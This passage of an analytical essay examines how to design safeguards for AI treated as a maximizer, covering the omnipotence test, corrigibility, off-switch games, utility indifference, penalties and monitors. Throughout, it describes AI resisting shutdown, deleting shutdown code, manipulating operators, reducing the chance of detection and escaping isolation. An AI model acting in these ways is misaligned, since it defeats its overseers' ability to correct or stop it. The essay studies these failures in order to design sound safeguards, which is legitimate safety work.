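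This division of labor answers most of Schneier's objections. Engineers count the costs when they choose the threat model, and then they only have to show that attacks within it will fail, not that no disaster could ever happen. A general might fear both that the enemy will read his orders and that a slow cipher will make them arrive too late. He can't choose between these fears by worst-case thinking, but he can by estimating how likely and how harmful each outcome is. The objection that worst-case thinking rewards ignorance is harder to answer, because engineers adopt the security mindset to protect themselves from what they have failed to imagine. They can at least base their assumptions on experience, as Shannon did when he said that enemies eventually discover the system.

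Choosing a threat model by likelihood can go wrong, as it did for the people who thought timing attacks on web servers were impractical. A reasonable compromise is to take precautions that require little effort without estimating the odds of an attack, and to estimate the odds before taking precautions that require a lot. This is compatible with Coral's view. She calls strict security measures non-negotiable only for someone who wants the system to be secure, for example against major governments, and whether to aim for that is a choice about the threat model.

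### Which conditions hold for a maximizer

Assuming the worst has worked well in cryptography because the adversaries are real, the threat model includes limits on what they can do, and the resulting problem has a solution that is practical to use. It is much less clear that all these conditions hold when the adversary is an AI modeled as a maximizer.

Kerckhoffs's readers knew that foreign armies wanted to read their messages, but whether trained AI systems search for ways around their restrictions is an empirical question. Researchers also dispute how closely machine learning resembles computer security. Unlike cryptographers, who can't choose their enemies, AI developers shape the system they are guarding against, and Arbital accepts that it should not be an adversary if everything goes right. If no safeguard can hold a maximizer, developers can try to build something else. A designer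 who has already decided to use a maximizer, though, is certainly dealing with a system that searches for gaps in its restrictions.

The comparison is weakest on the threat model, because calling an AI a maximizer describes how it chooses but not what it knows or can do. A maximizer that can only play tic-tac-toe needs no safeguards, and no safeguard would stop one with unlimited abilities. Arbital distinguishes security against a little brother, against a major government and against a superintelligence, and calls the last of these "unobtainable". Even a computer with no network connection might use its memory chips as a radio to transmit data. Its designers could block the signal with a metal enclosure, but they couldn't be sure they had thought of everything.

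To make the problem as definite as Shannon's, a designer would have to specify limits on the AI, for example that it has only certain tools, can't find flaws in a particular piece of software, and communicates with people only through fixed forms. The designer could then assume that the AI makes the best possible use of what it has. But these limits may no longer hold as AI improves. Cryptographers have a similar problem when computers get faster, but they can often handle it by using longer keys. There is no equally simple adjustment for an AI that has become better at deceiving its supervisors.

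Shannon could also prove that his problem had a solution and calculate how much key it required. Nobody has a comparable result for a capable maximizer in the real world, and some known theorems are discouraging. Thornley, for example, proved that agents of this kind will usually try to influence whether their shutdown button is pressed. A designer therefore can't assume that a solution exists, though this doesn't show that every safeguard must fail.

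Even if a secure method of controlling AI exists, it may be too expensive. Hashing a password costs almost nothing, but a commenter on Arbital's page noted that some approaches to controlling AI might make it 100 times as expensive to run, and that others would work only if AI development took an unlikely course. The commenter therefore saw a choice between failing because nobody will use the method and failing because of a flaw that only a security mindset would reveal. They planned to find workable methods first and become more cautious later, and guessed that this would also have been the right approach in the early days of cryptography.

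Waiting is dangerous because some flaws are very hard to remove afterward. Saltzer describes a large operating system whose designers gave each part only a little protected memory, to keep the system small. Programmers ran out of room and put critical data where users could change it. Despite many later attempts to repair it, the system never became acceptably secure.

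## What the standard asks of an AI design

On the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes rules for judging an AI design by what the AI would do with unlimited knowledge and power. A designer who copied the cryptographers would instead start by writing down what the AI can know and do, then build safeguards that hold within those limits. Yudkowsky thinks this is the wrong place to start with an AI that may outgrow its designers. His rules are a design standard and not a forecast, because a design can fail them even if everyone agrees that the AI will never have that much power.

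### The omnipotence test

The best-known rule comes from Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, which Yudkowsky and other contributors last edited in 2016. Designers suppose that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. The design passes if the AI would still do what they intended, or would at least avoid catastrophe or fail safely. If it would do serious harm, the designers should treat that as a bug. The test covers agents that act in the real world, so it doesn't apply to a tic-tac-toe program.

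The market-report agent stays offline only while its chance of getting away with going online is below about 83%. An omnipotent agent can't fail, so the penalty for failure drops out of the calculation, and the agent compares 101 for success with 100 for obeying and goes online. If it could do serious harm there, the design fails the test, and a better monitor or a harsher penalty would not help. The designers would have to change the agent's preferences so that it values going online no more than obeying.

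The test can also expose a flaw that would not show in ordinary use. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of a general-purpose agent that maximizes a reward signal. According to Arbital, Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. As long as AIXI is too weak to do that, it earns the most reward by pleasing its creators, so they would see only good behavior.

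An AI can meet the standard without being able to use unlimited power well, because it could notice that something strange has happened, save its state to disk and stop. A plan for programmers to watch an AI for jumps in ability and press a pause button when they see one works only if no jump is too fast for them to react. In a design that meets the standard, the AI itself detects any new ability that nobody has vetted and does not use it until a programmer approves.

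Whitelisting, or allowing only approved kinds of plan, has a similar advantage over banning bad ones. If many new options suddenly become available, an AI with a whitelist won't take any of them until its users approve it, while an AI with a list of banned plans may take any that nobody thought to ban. Passing the test doesn't establish that a design would also be safe in a weaker AI or one that makes mistakes.

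### No search for a way out

The omnipotence test is a special case of Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, under which developers should design an AI so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. In particular, developers should not run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them or get around a safeguard, even if they expect the search to find nothing.

Suppose developers ask an AI to put one strawberry on a plate, and it searches for ways to do this. Some of them might use the internet, so the developers disconnect the computer. They are now relying on the AI to find no route to the internet, which requires them to have blocked every route it might consider. Even if they have, the AI is using computing power to search for something they hope doesn't exist. Yudkowsky compares this to building a toaster with one part that heats the bread and a tiny refrigerator that cools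 it down again.

This principle applies to what an AI computes as well as what it does. When the market-report agent stays offline, its behavior is harmless, but its design still violates the principle, because the agent considered a way around the ban and rejected it only because of the odds. Behavior alone doesn't reveal this, so the principle is hard to check in a trained system, whose inner workings engineers understand poorly.

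### The argument for the rules

The argument for both rules rests on three premises:

1. Developers choose what their program computes.
2. Nobody can reliably limit what a capable AI will find or do.
3. A failure in an unlikely case shows a general flaw in the design.

If all three are true, developers who count on an AI being too weak to hurt them are relying on a guess, when they could have built an AI that doesn't depend on one.

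The claim that developers choose what the program computes is almost trivially true of hand-written software. Everything such a program does follows from their code, or from code that their code wrote, so they can rewrite a program that looks for ways to hurt them. The claim is less clearly true of trained systems. As MIRI notes, it is easier to write a program that finds a good machine translation system than to write the translation system directly, and a powerful enough search might find a system that is itself optimizing for something. Developers choose the training data, the rewards, and whether to run the result, but they don't choose each computation and may not know that the system is running a harmful search. They are still responsible for running it, but they can't simply follow Yudkowsky's advice to write different code.

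The premise that nobody can limit what a capable AI will find supports a design standard, but it is itself a forecast. The history of timing attacks is some evidence for it, since competent people were wrong about what an attacker could do over a network. Arbital adds that the escapes people can describe, such as using memory chips as a radio or talking the operators into letting the AI out, would not be the real surprises. The premise is meant for systems that might out-think people, and it is less convincing for something like a spam filter, whose limits people can be confident about.

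Yudkowsky supports the last premise with an example from spaceflight. Suppose NASA found that its software would crash, and a rocket's engines would explode, if four planets lined up. Even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, the engineers would conclude that the software handles some general class of situations wrongly, and that the alignment is merely the case they happened to notice. Similarly, the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that causes a crash as a security flaw, however exotic it is, because it shows that the program can behave in ways they did not intend.

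But an unlikely failure matters in this way only if it has the same cause as likelier ones. Every bridge would collapse under unlimited weight, and engineers don't consider that a design flaw. The market-report agent does have the kind of flaw Yudkowsky means. Because it values success more than obedience, it would go online if its chance of success were 100%, and also if it were 84%, which a careless monitor might easily give it. Another system might behave badly with unlimited power only because nothing in its training resembled having a billion new options. That failure would be weak evidence of how it behaves with ten options, though the designers could still have it stop when its situation becomes that strange.

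Rocket software also has a specification, so engineers can say what the correct behavior is. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* considers whether such methods apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, and answers "in one sense, no, obviously not". Its example is an AGI that makes $250 billion as Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running an innovative company. Nobody could write down in advance what such an AI should do in every situation. The omnipotence test doesn't require a full specification, since an AI can pass by stopping, but designers still need a way to define the harm it must avoid.

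### Why a list of bans is not enough

Yudkowsky argues against trying to pass the test by finding each harmful plan and penalizing it. His main argument is the nearest unblocked strategy. If an AI's best plan is X, and its designers add a penalty that covers X, the AI's new best plan may be the closest thing to X that the penalty doesn't cover.

The happiness-maximizing AI might score giving people heroin at 90, giving them cocaine at 89 and telling them jokes at 20. If the programmers subtract 100 points for heroin, its score falls to −10, and the AI switches to cocaine rather than going back to jokes. In Arbital's version, the programmers eventually ban the AI from forcing any mind-altering drug on anyone. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, and then to run advertisements persuading people to take heroin voluntarily.

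After the programmers ban the advertisements too, the AI returns to harmless chores, but the bans have removed only the harmful plans it could think of at its current level of ability. As it grows more capable, it reaches the point where the programmers can no longer edit it against its will, and then it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates. Good behavior after a round of patches is therefore weak evidence about what the AI will do once it has more options.

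Yudkowsky gives three preconditions for this pattern:

- The AI chooses plans for their consequences, or runs some similar search, so that whatever recommended the banned plan also recommends its neighbors.
- The domain is too rich for designers to be sure they have described all the relevant neighbors. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, they can check every square.
- The designers have not given the AI an exact definition of what they value. Chess is too rich for anyone to list all the good moves, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its idea of good play.

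Designers can avoid the problem by removing any one of these. Whitelisting deals with the richness of the domain, since the designers only have to describe some safe plans and not all the dangerous ones. An exact definition of value would let them tell the AI to make people happy, but not in any way they would dislike, without further instructions. Yudkowsky thinks such an instruction is much longer than it sounds. "Poisonous" is a single word, but an exact description of which molecules are poisonous would be very complicated, and he expects human values to be at least as hard to specify with labeled examples.

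He also points to people who obey the letter of the law. When a government bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to something that barely escapes the ban. This shows that the pattern occurs in agents that are far from perfect maximizers, although he concedes that people are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms.

A commenter on the page agreed with most of this but doubted that it would matter much. The commenter argued that any design with this problem is probably unworkable for many other reasons, so reasonable people will be working on something else. The reply was that advanced agents will at some point take the maximum of something over a rich space, including agents whose designers meant them to do only what people approve of. Neither prediction affects the rule that a design should fail if it depends on a growing list of bans, though few people will want to break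 that rule if the commenter is right.

### What an off-switch requires

The off-switch is the simplest safeguard to test against these rules, and it turns out to need a lot from the AI. In what follows, an AI "wants" an outcome if the outcome raises the score by which it chooses its actions, so the word implies nothing about feelings. The non-adversarial principle requires that:

- the AI wants the off-switch to exist;
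- it wants to suspend itself to disk after someone presses the switch;
- it wants the switch to reflect what its operators decide, including when they change their minds;
- it does not want to influence them to press the switch, or not to press it;
- it does not want the press to have any effect, or prevent any, beyond an orderly suspension.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had studied nearly the same problem in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. They also require the AI to pass the shutdown behavior on to any new system it creates and to keep it when it modifies itself, a condition missing from the list above. Nayebi (2026) still uses their conditions to define corrigibility, and presents it as a more neutral target than specifying all of human value.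 The conditions don't require an AI to have any view about what makes a good life.

The conditions are hard to meet together because almost any task gives an AI a reason to keep running. An AI can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. Each time its designers rule out one way of getting the coffee fetched, the AI looks for another. If they reward it for having an off-switch, it will keep the switch but try to stop anyone from pressing it. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever its operators want to press it, it will try to keep them from wanting to. If they make it want to shut down once the switch is pressed, it may first build a second program to fetch the coffee.

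A more mathematical approach is to make the AI indifferent to whether its shutdown switch is pressed. In Thornley's simplest case, an agent's gain from preventing a press is proportional to u − v, the value of staying on minus the value of shutting down. An omnipotent agent can always prevent a press, so guarding the switch won't work. But if the designers give the agent a bonus for shutting down that makes v exactly equal to u, the gain is zero however powerful the agent is. The agent then has no reason to prevent a press or to cause one.

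But such an agent also has no reason to keep the switch working. Suppose the shutdown code takes up storage, and the agent could improve its work by 0.1 points by deleting the code and using the space. If the bonus always makes up for whatever the agent loses when someone presses the switch, the agent loses nothing by deleting the code, so a maximizer deletes it for the 0.1 points. Yudkowsky's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* argues that AIs that rewrite themselves would likewise tend to leave out safety code they are indifferent to. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, getting an AI to preserve its switch without trying to cause or prevent a press is an open problem.

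An AI that is too intent on preserving its safeguards could also be dangerous. Yudkowsky imagines one that notices a damaged off-switch, reports it and, if nobody responds, repairs it. He would want this only if the designers were confident that the AI would not replace the switch with its own idea of a better one. An AI that badly wanted to stay inside a sealed computer might build a superintelligence outside to make sure it stayed there. For most safeguards, he would settle for an AI that leaves them alone.

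Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, considers the opposite design, an AI whose goal is to shut down. Such an AI will press its off-switch if it can reach it, and an omnipotent version would presumably do so at once. That is a safe failure, so the design does well on the omnipotence test. But it breaks the rule against influencing the operators. If they keep the switch out of the AI's reach, the AI has a reason to make them want to press it, perhaps by frightening them.

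The designers could instead try to build an AI that never thinks about its off-switch, so that none of its plans could take the switch into account. But the switch is part of the world, and an AI that looks for the best explanation of what it observes will tend to discover it. According to Arbital, nobody yet knows how to prevent this in general. In 2015 Soares and colleagues reported that no proposal had met all their conditions, and called even this simple problem "wide-open".

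### Motives first, barriers second

These requirements are almost entirely about what the AI wants, and none is about how strongly to guard the switch. Yudkowsky wants designers to assume a maximizer so that they notice when a design would need containment strong enough to hold one, and then build a different AI instead of trying to contain it. He considers containment hopeless against an AI much smarter than its guards.

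Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* compares three ways to keep an AI from doing harm on the internet. Developers can direct the AI by giving it good aims and enough understanding to use the internet well. They can limit it by building it not to think or act in areas they haven't approved, so that it ignores an internet connection that suddenly appears. They oppose it when they assume it would misuse the internet and try to keep it offline, for example by disconnecting the computer. Under the non-adversarial principle, developers should rely on directing or limiting and use opposition only as a fallback.

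Designers should still build barriers as a fallback. A nuclear power plant has a concrete shell in case the core melts down, but its operators don't treat the shell as a reason to allow a meltdown. Similarly, Yudkowsky, in *Niceness is the first line of defense*, wants designers to begin by pretending that the barriers don't exist, so that they concentrate on building an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone. Then they should assume they have failed, and add barriers that could prevent a total catastrophe if the AI's powers are realistic. At that stage, estimates of what the AI can do are useful again, and the designers return to something like a cryptographer's threat model. If the AI ever tries to escape, they should be shocked and look for the assumption that failed, even if the barrier held.

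This order is harder to follow for a developer who can't determine a trained system's motives. The developer can test a barrier by attacking it, but may have no comparable test for motives, and so could end up relying mostly on the barriers regardless of the plan. Under Yudkowsky's rules, this would be a reason not to deploy the system, while a developer who thinks dangerous motives are unlikely might accept the risk.

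### Are large gaps in capability likely enough to matter?

In the comments on the omnipotence test, one commenter questioned whether a system with many interacting parts, or a world with many AIs, must stay safe even if one part or one AI becomes omniscient and the others do not. The commenter agreed that this would be nice to have but thought it ambitious, and didn't expect large gaps in power to open up without the AIs that design new AIs noticing. On this view, whether it is useful to design for such gaps depends on how plausible they are. The commenter also rejected the argument that a design that fails at an enormous gap can't be trusted at a realistic one, because designers can say fairly precisely how small the gap must be for the design to be safe.

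The reply was that a system is badly designed if it becomes unsafe when part A gets much smarter than part B. Its designers should have made it detect when A gets too far ahead, and then limit A or suspend the whole system. The person replying also asked what would keep the system safe if A did get far ahead. Another reader pointed out that the commenter had never called that situation safe, only unlikely.

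The commenter made a forecast about gaps in capability, and the reply applied a design standard, so they could both be right. But the forecast still affects how much effort the precaution is worth. Suppose one part of a system proposes plans and another checks them for danger. If the designers can easily compare the two parts' capabilities and stop the system when the gap gets too wide, they should probably do so, even if they agree that a wide gap is unlikely. If they could meet the standard only by making the checker safe against a planner of unlimited intelligence, the commenter's forecast would be a good reason to put the effort elsewhere.

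A designer who adds a check that stops the system when the gap is too large no longer has to assume that large gaps won't occur, but does have to assume that the check will detect them before the stronger part can hide or exploit them. A method that detects slow changes might miss a sudden one.

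## Whether safety against a maximizer carries over to other systems

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris argues that solutions designed for pessimistic assumptions also work in easier situations, though the reverse may not be true. If he is right, a safeguard that can contain a maximizer should also contain anything less capable, and developers can use the maximizer as a design standard without knowing what kind of agent training will produce.

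A design that is safe in a harder situation is also safe in an easier one if everything that could go wrong in the easier one could also go wrong in the harder one. A cipher that defeats an eavesdropper who reads every message also defeats one who reads a tenth of them, because the second eavesdropper sees nothing that the first doesn't. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) gives a similar example about computers that have to agree on a decision. A protocol that works even if a certain number of them behave arbitrarily also works if that number crash, because crashing is one kind of arbitrary behavior.

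An error-prone AI may have fewer abilities than a maximizer, but it might also do things a maximizer never would, such as break a rule when it stands to lose by doing so. A safeguard that relies on the AI to avoid such mistakes could contain a maximizer but not an error-prone AI.

### Safeguards that work for any agent

Shlegeris doesn't sort safeguards by whether they carry over, but a simple argument shows that some of them do. Suppose that none of the actions open to an AI would do serious harm. The AI will then choose a harmless action whether it maximizes, tosses a coin or has a bug. If A is the set of available actions and c is any rule for choosing one of them:

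If every action in A is safe, then c(A) is safe.

An AI that writes market reports on a computer with no possible connection to the outside can't go online, deliberately or by accident. The same is true of an AI with fewer options. But a more skilful AI may have more options, such as using the computer's memory chips as a radio, so designers have to consider what a more capable system could do.

A safeguard can also work by leaving nothing to gain. Hashing stored passwords protects them from both thieves and careless programs, as long as nobody can reverse the hashes or guess the passwords.

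A penalty leaves the harmful actions available and is meant only to ensure that none of them has the highest expected utility. It therefore works only if the AI reliably finds the action with the highest expected utility.

Designers could require a design to be safe against maximizers of every possible utility function. For any harmful action, some utility function ranks it first, so a design that meets this requirement must leave no harmful actions available. It is then safe with any agent that has the same options. But an AI that does useful work in the world will nearly always have some harmful options. Most proposals therefore assume something about what the AI values, and then it matters how well the AI pursues those values.

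### A penalty that relies on good judgment

Suppose an AI gains 1 point by breaching a restriction and loses 100 points if a monitor detects the breach, which happens 5% of the time:

EU(breach) = 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4

Obeying is worth 0, which is more than the expected value of a breach, so a maximizer never breaches the restriction. Another AI might have the same utility function and beliefs but make the wrong choice in 2% of cases. In 10,000 opportunities, it would commit about 200 breaches, and the monitor would detect about 10 of them. Developers who had analyzed only the maximizer would have expected no breaches.

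A more capable maximizer could also defeat the penalty by making detection less likely. If it cuts the chance of detection to 0.5%, a breach is worth 1 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, so it breaches the restriction every time. The penalty therefore works only on an AI that is competent enough to see that a breach is a bad bet but can't get the chance of detection below the break-even point of 1%.

Whether a larger penalty would help the error-prone AI depends on why it makes mistakes. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model called quantal response, in which an agent is less likely to make a mistake the more expected utility it would lose. The probability of each choice is proportional to exp(λ × EU), where EU is the choice's expected utility and a higher λ means fewer mistakes. Such an agent has a λ of about 0.97 if it breaches 2% of the time when a breach is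 worth −4. Doubling the penalty to 200 makes a breach worth −9, and the rate falls to about 0.016%.

But an AI might breach the restriction because it doesn't recognize its action as a breach, or because a bug sends the wrong command. Doubling the penalty would prevent neither mistake. Developers who rely on a penalty need to know what kinds of mistakes their AI makes, as well as how many.

### The off-switch game

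An AI might accept an off-switch without any threat of punishment if it thinks people know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Acting has an unknown utility U for the human, while switching off has a utility of 0.

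If the human always decides correctly, a robot that asks gets U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. Asking is therefore never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility for Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once has an expected utility of 40. If Rob asks, Alice has a 90% chance of approving, and the hotel is then worth 45 on average. Asking has an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob asks.

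Rob asks to gain half a point, much as the market-report agent went online to gain 0.4 points. Acting on small gains makes the maximizer safer here, since an AI that ignored half a point might not ask.

Such carelessness would do Alice fairly little harm, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't discuss this. Rob's utility is the same as Alice's, so she loses only half a point on average each time Rob forgets to ask. In the penalty example, the 4 points are the AI's own expected loss, and people could lose far more. The off-switch game therefore tolerates an erratic agent better than a penalty does, as long as Rob's beliefs about Alice are accurate.

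Neth then supposes that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears it or because she is deceiving herself:

EU(ask) = 0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

If ε is above about 1.2%, Rob books the hotel without asking. At 2%, for example, Alice's correct refusals would save her an average of 0.49 points, but her mistaken refusals would lose her 0.81. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extend this comparison to any beliefs the robot has about its action and about human error. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show an off-switch to a toddler it was taking to preschool.

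A robot that knows more about people has less reason to ask them. If Rob learned enough to narrow the range to between −2 and 98, asking would be only 0.02 points better than booking, and Rob would stop asking if Alice's answers were misleading more than about once in 2,400 times. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise concludes that the incentive to preserve an off-switch doesn't extend to an agent that treats its goal as settled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn what people want might disable its switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. So this safeguard could weaken as an AI improves, even if the AI still wants to help.

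According to Neth, the theorem also assumes that the robot maximizes expected utility, has perfect access to the human's preferences, and is certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes might refuse even free information, in case it is misleading. Exact conditionalization can also require an impractical amount of computation, and an agent that knows it might update incorrectly can have good reason not to learn more.

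Some later work relaxes the assumptions about the human but not about the robot. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a human who sometimes can't tell two similar options apart, but their robot still maximizes expected utility. Neth sees a general dilemma here. Researchers can prove interesting guarantees if they make strong assumptions about an agent's rationality, but those guarantees may not apply to real systems. Weaker assumptions apply to more systems, but researchers can prove little from them.

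A programming error can remove the guarantee even if the AI maximizes perfectly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines an AI choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows what the risky action is worth and can advise the AI. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the AI count the bad outcome as +54 instead of −50. In 5% of cases the risky action is bad and the AI has the error, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value, and since no other case is worth more than 2, the AI does more harm than good on average.

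Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the AI can choose whether to obey it, because a faulty AI has no reason to. Carey gets a better result by hard-coding the AI to shut down when told to, so that it can't ignore the button. The human can then get 1 point from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, which averages 0.9 if the AI has a 90% chance of working. This approach fails if a faulty AI can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately and that the AI has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore.

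### Utility indifference

Designers could instead rely on a bonus that makes the AI indifferent to whether its off-switch is pressed. Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) introduced the idea with a story about a guard who will blow up an AI at any hint of defection. The AI has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, unless it is indifferent to the explosion.

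Soares and colleagues study a version for shutdown buttons. Their AI uses a normal utility function, U_N, unless someone presses the button. If someone does, it uses a shutdown utility function, U_S, plus a correction f that depends on the action it took earlier:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here E[U_N | not pressed, a] is the expected value of U_N if the AI takes action a and nobody presses the button. The correction depends on the action, so it adjusts when the AI's prospects change. With a fixed bonus, an AI that had just won the lottery would have a new reason to avoid being shut down. Soares and colleagues prove that the AI will not accept any loss, however small, to change the probability that someone presses the button.

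The proof requires the AI to maximize exactly, but not to have accurate beliefs about people. If blocking the button took no effort or resources, it would have the same expected utility as leaving the button alone, and a maximizer could do either. If blocking it takes slightly more effort, a maximizer leaves it alone, but an agent that makes small random errors might still block it about half the time. Carey points out that the behavior of a precisely indifferent AI is often undefined. The AI could let the human decide whenever it is indifferent, but then it would defer whenever it could affect the chance of shutdown, and would have little autonomy left.

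Ties between targets have caused problems in models of computer security. Rahman and colleagues study a defender who places decoys on a network and an attacker who then chooses a target. The usual assumption is that an attacker with several equally good targets will choose the one that is best for the defender. A slightly random attacker spreads its attacks among them instead. Defenses that allowed for such an attacker did better than those built on the usual assumption in all 144 simulated scenarios in which the defender had misjudged how rational the attacker was. Most of the advantage came from how the two kinds of defense handled ties, not from covering more targets.

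Indifference also has to be more exact for a more capable AI. Suppose the correction is slightly wrong, so that staying on is still worth 2 points more than being shut down, and the AI could gain 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points on average by reducing the probability that the button is pressed from 50% to 10%. If this took 1 point's worth of effort, the AI would leave the button alone, but a more skilful AI that needed only 0.5 points' worth would interfere. Soares and colleagues make the general point in a footnote that the balance must become more exact as manipulation takes less effort.

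Even with a perfect correction, a maximizer could exploit a flaw that a less thorough agent might overlook. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The AI expects 5 points if it just watches, but it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] would be 10. The correction makes a press worth the same amount, so the AI builds the arm, behaving as if this made heads more likely even though it doesn't.

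Later proposals change what the AI maximizes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can make a maximizer meet all five of the conditions that Soares and colleagues set, across a broad class of decision problems. It proposes separate objectives in a strict order, with the task ranked below the safety objectives, so that no gain on the task could outweigh them. An AI that misjudged whether an action was safe could still do harm. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method that meets four of the five conditions, with an extension for the other. Unlike the off-switch game, it doesn't require an AI that already tries to satisfy human preferences.

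### Maximizing, malicious and erratic agents

A maximizer is not necessarily the most dangerous agent a safeguard could face. *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025) distinguishes selfish agents from malicious ones, which gain from making a system work badly or from other people's losses. A maximizer is malicious only if its utility function rewards harm. Suppose a malicious AI in the penalty example values the harm from a breach at 10 points, on top of the 1 point any AI would gain. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 5 points, so the AI commits the breach for a net gain of 11 − 5 = 6 points.

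The table shows how often each agent would breach the restriction. The erratic agent has the maximizer's utility function but makes the wrong choice 2% of the time.

| Agent | Penalty of 100, 5% detection | Penalty of 100, 0.5% detection | No way to breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Never | Always | Never |
| Erratic agent | 2% of the time | 98% of the time | Never |
| Malicious agent | Always | Always | Never |

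At 5% detection, the maximizer is the safest of the three, so a designer who tested the penalty only against a maximizer would see only the easiest case. At 0.5%, the maximizer is as bad as the malicious agent, and the erratic agent is slightly safer than both because of its mistakes.

In the games that Rahman and colleagues studied, the most damaging attacker was "a moderately confused one rather than a flawless one". A flawless attacker is probably easier to predict and therefore to trap, and a nearly random one is a weak opponent. The games simulated decoys on two computer networks, so they are weak evidence about how dangerous a confused AI would be. But they are a counterexample to the idea that preparing for a perfect maximizer always prepares a defender for the worst.

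Computer scientists who design shared systems have faced the same problem. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) built a backup service in which people's computers store each other's files. They assumed that some computers would be "rational", breaking the rules if and only if they gained by it, and that others would be "Byzantine", meaning that they might do anything, because of a fault or out of malice. A system designed only for rational computers could fail if a single one broke, while designing only for arbitrary faults requires assuming a limit on how many computers misbehave, which is unrealistic if all of them can gain by cheating.

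Aiyer and colleagues therefore designed protocols that allow any number of the computers to be rational and just under a third to be Byzantine. Their prototype could back up 100 megabytes in less than four minutes and guaranteed that users could recover their data even if three computers failed. So designing for several kinds of agent can be practical, at least for a system with a narrow task and precise rules.

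Even a system that tolerates arbitrary faults may not withstand a deliberate attack. *Schneider on Security* calls it an oversimplification to assume otherwise. One reason is that a single shared flaw could let an attacker take over every computer in the system, causing more faults than it can tolerate. Developers who use several copies of one AI model to check each other would have a similar problem, because an input that fools one copy might fool them all.

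### Which safeguards to check against several agents

Designers should check incentive-based safeguards, such as penalties, rewards for shutting down, utility indifference and the off-switch game, against several models of the agent. They could begin with a maximizer, then repeat the analysis with one that is better at avoiding detection or can tamper with the switch more easily. They could also model an erratic agent to see how much harm a given rate of mistakes could do, and a malicious one to see whether the safeguard depends on the AI having no interest in causing harm.

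Safeguards that remove harmful options depend less on how the agent chooses, because it can't take an option that has been removed. The main question is whether a more capable AI could find an option that the designers missed. A maximizer is a good model for this because it will use any such option that benefits it. A malicious agent would also use options that benefit nobody, so designers should not ignore a gap just because they can't see why an AI would want to use it.

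A monitor that detects breaches afterward can only deter an AI, but one that blocks them beforehand also protects people from an AI that doesn't respond to deterrence. If an erratic AI attempts 200 breaches and the monitor blocks 95% of them, about 10 will succeed. A maximizer that learned which attempts the monitor misses could succeed every time. The maximizer is therefore harder to block, and a monitor that stopped all of its attempts would probably stop most accidental breaches too, although an accident could take a form that a maximizer would have had no reason to try.

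Experience with security suggests that designers should look for ordinary mistakes as well as clever attacks. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, compares designing for a hostile opponent to programming a computer that gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Anderson and Needham hope the lessons from this problem will help with the more common one of random errors. But they report that most security failures in banking systems and utility meters came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. In one prepaid electricity system, the designers protected the amount of credit on each token but not the price per unit. People could therefore make tokens that set the price at a fraction of a cent and kept a meter running almost forever.

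## Assuming bad motives in constitutional design

In *Essays Moral, Political and Literary* (1741–58), David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" who cares only about his private interest. He added that it seems strange for a maxim to be "true in politics" but "false in fact". He recommended the assumption as a design standard but rejected it as a prediction of how people behave, much as a cryptographer assumes an eavesdropper who may not exist.

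Hume's reason was that a constitution without checks leaves citizens with only their rulers' good will to protect them, which he considered no security at all. He also thought the maxim was closer to the truth in public than in private life, because people will do things for their party that they would not do for themselves. *Are Two Knaves Better than One?* (Farrant and Paganelli, 2005) explains this in terms of reputation. A merchant who cheats a customer bears all the disgrace, but someone who helps a party of 100 to cheat bears only about a hundredth of it. So Hume's standard rests partly on a forecast of how people behave in the positions a constitution governs.

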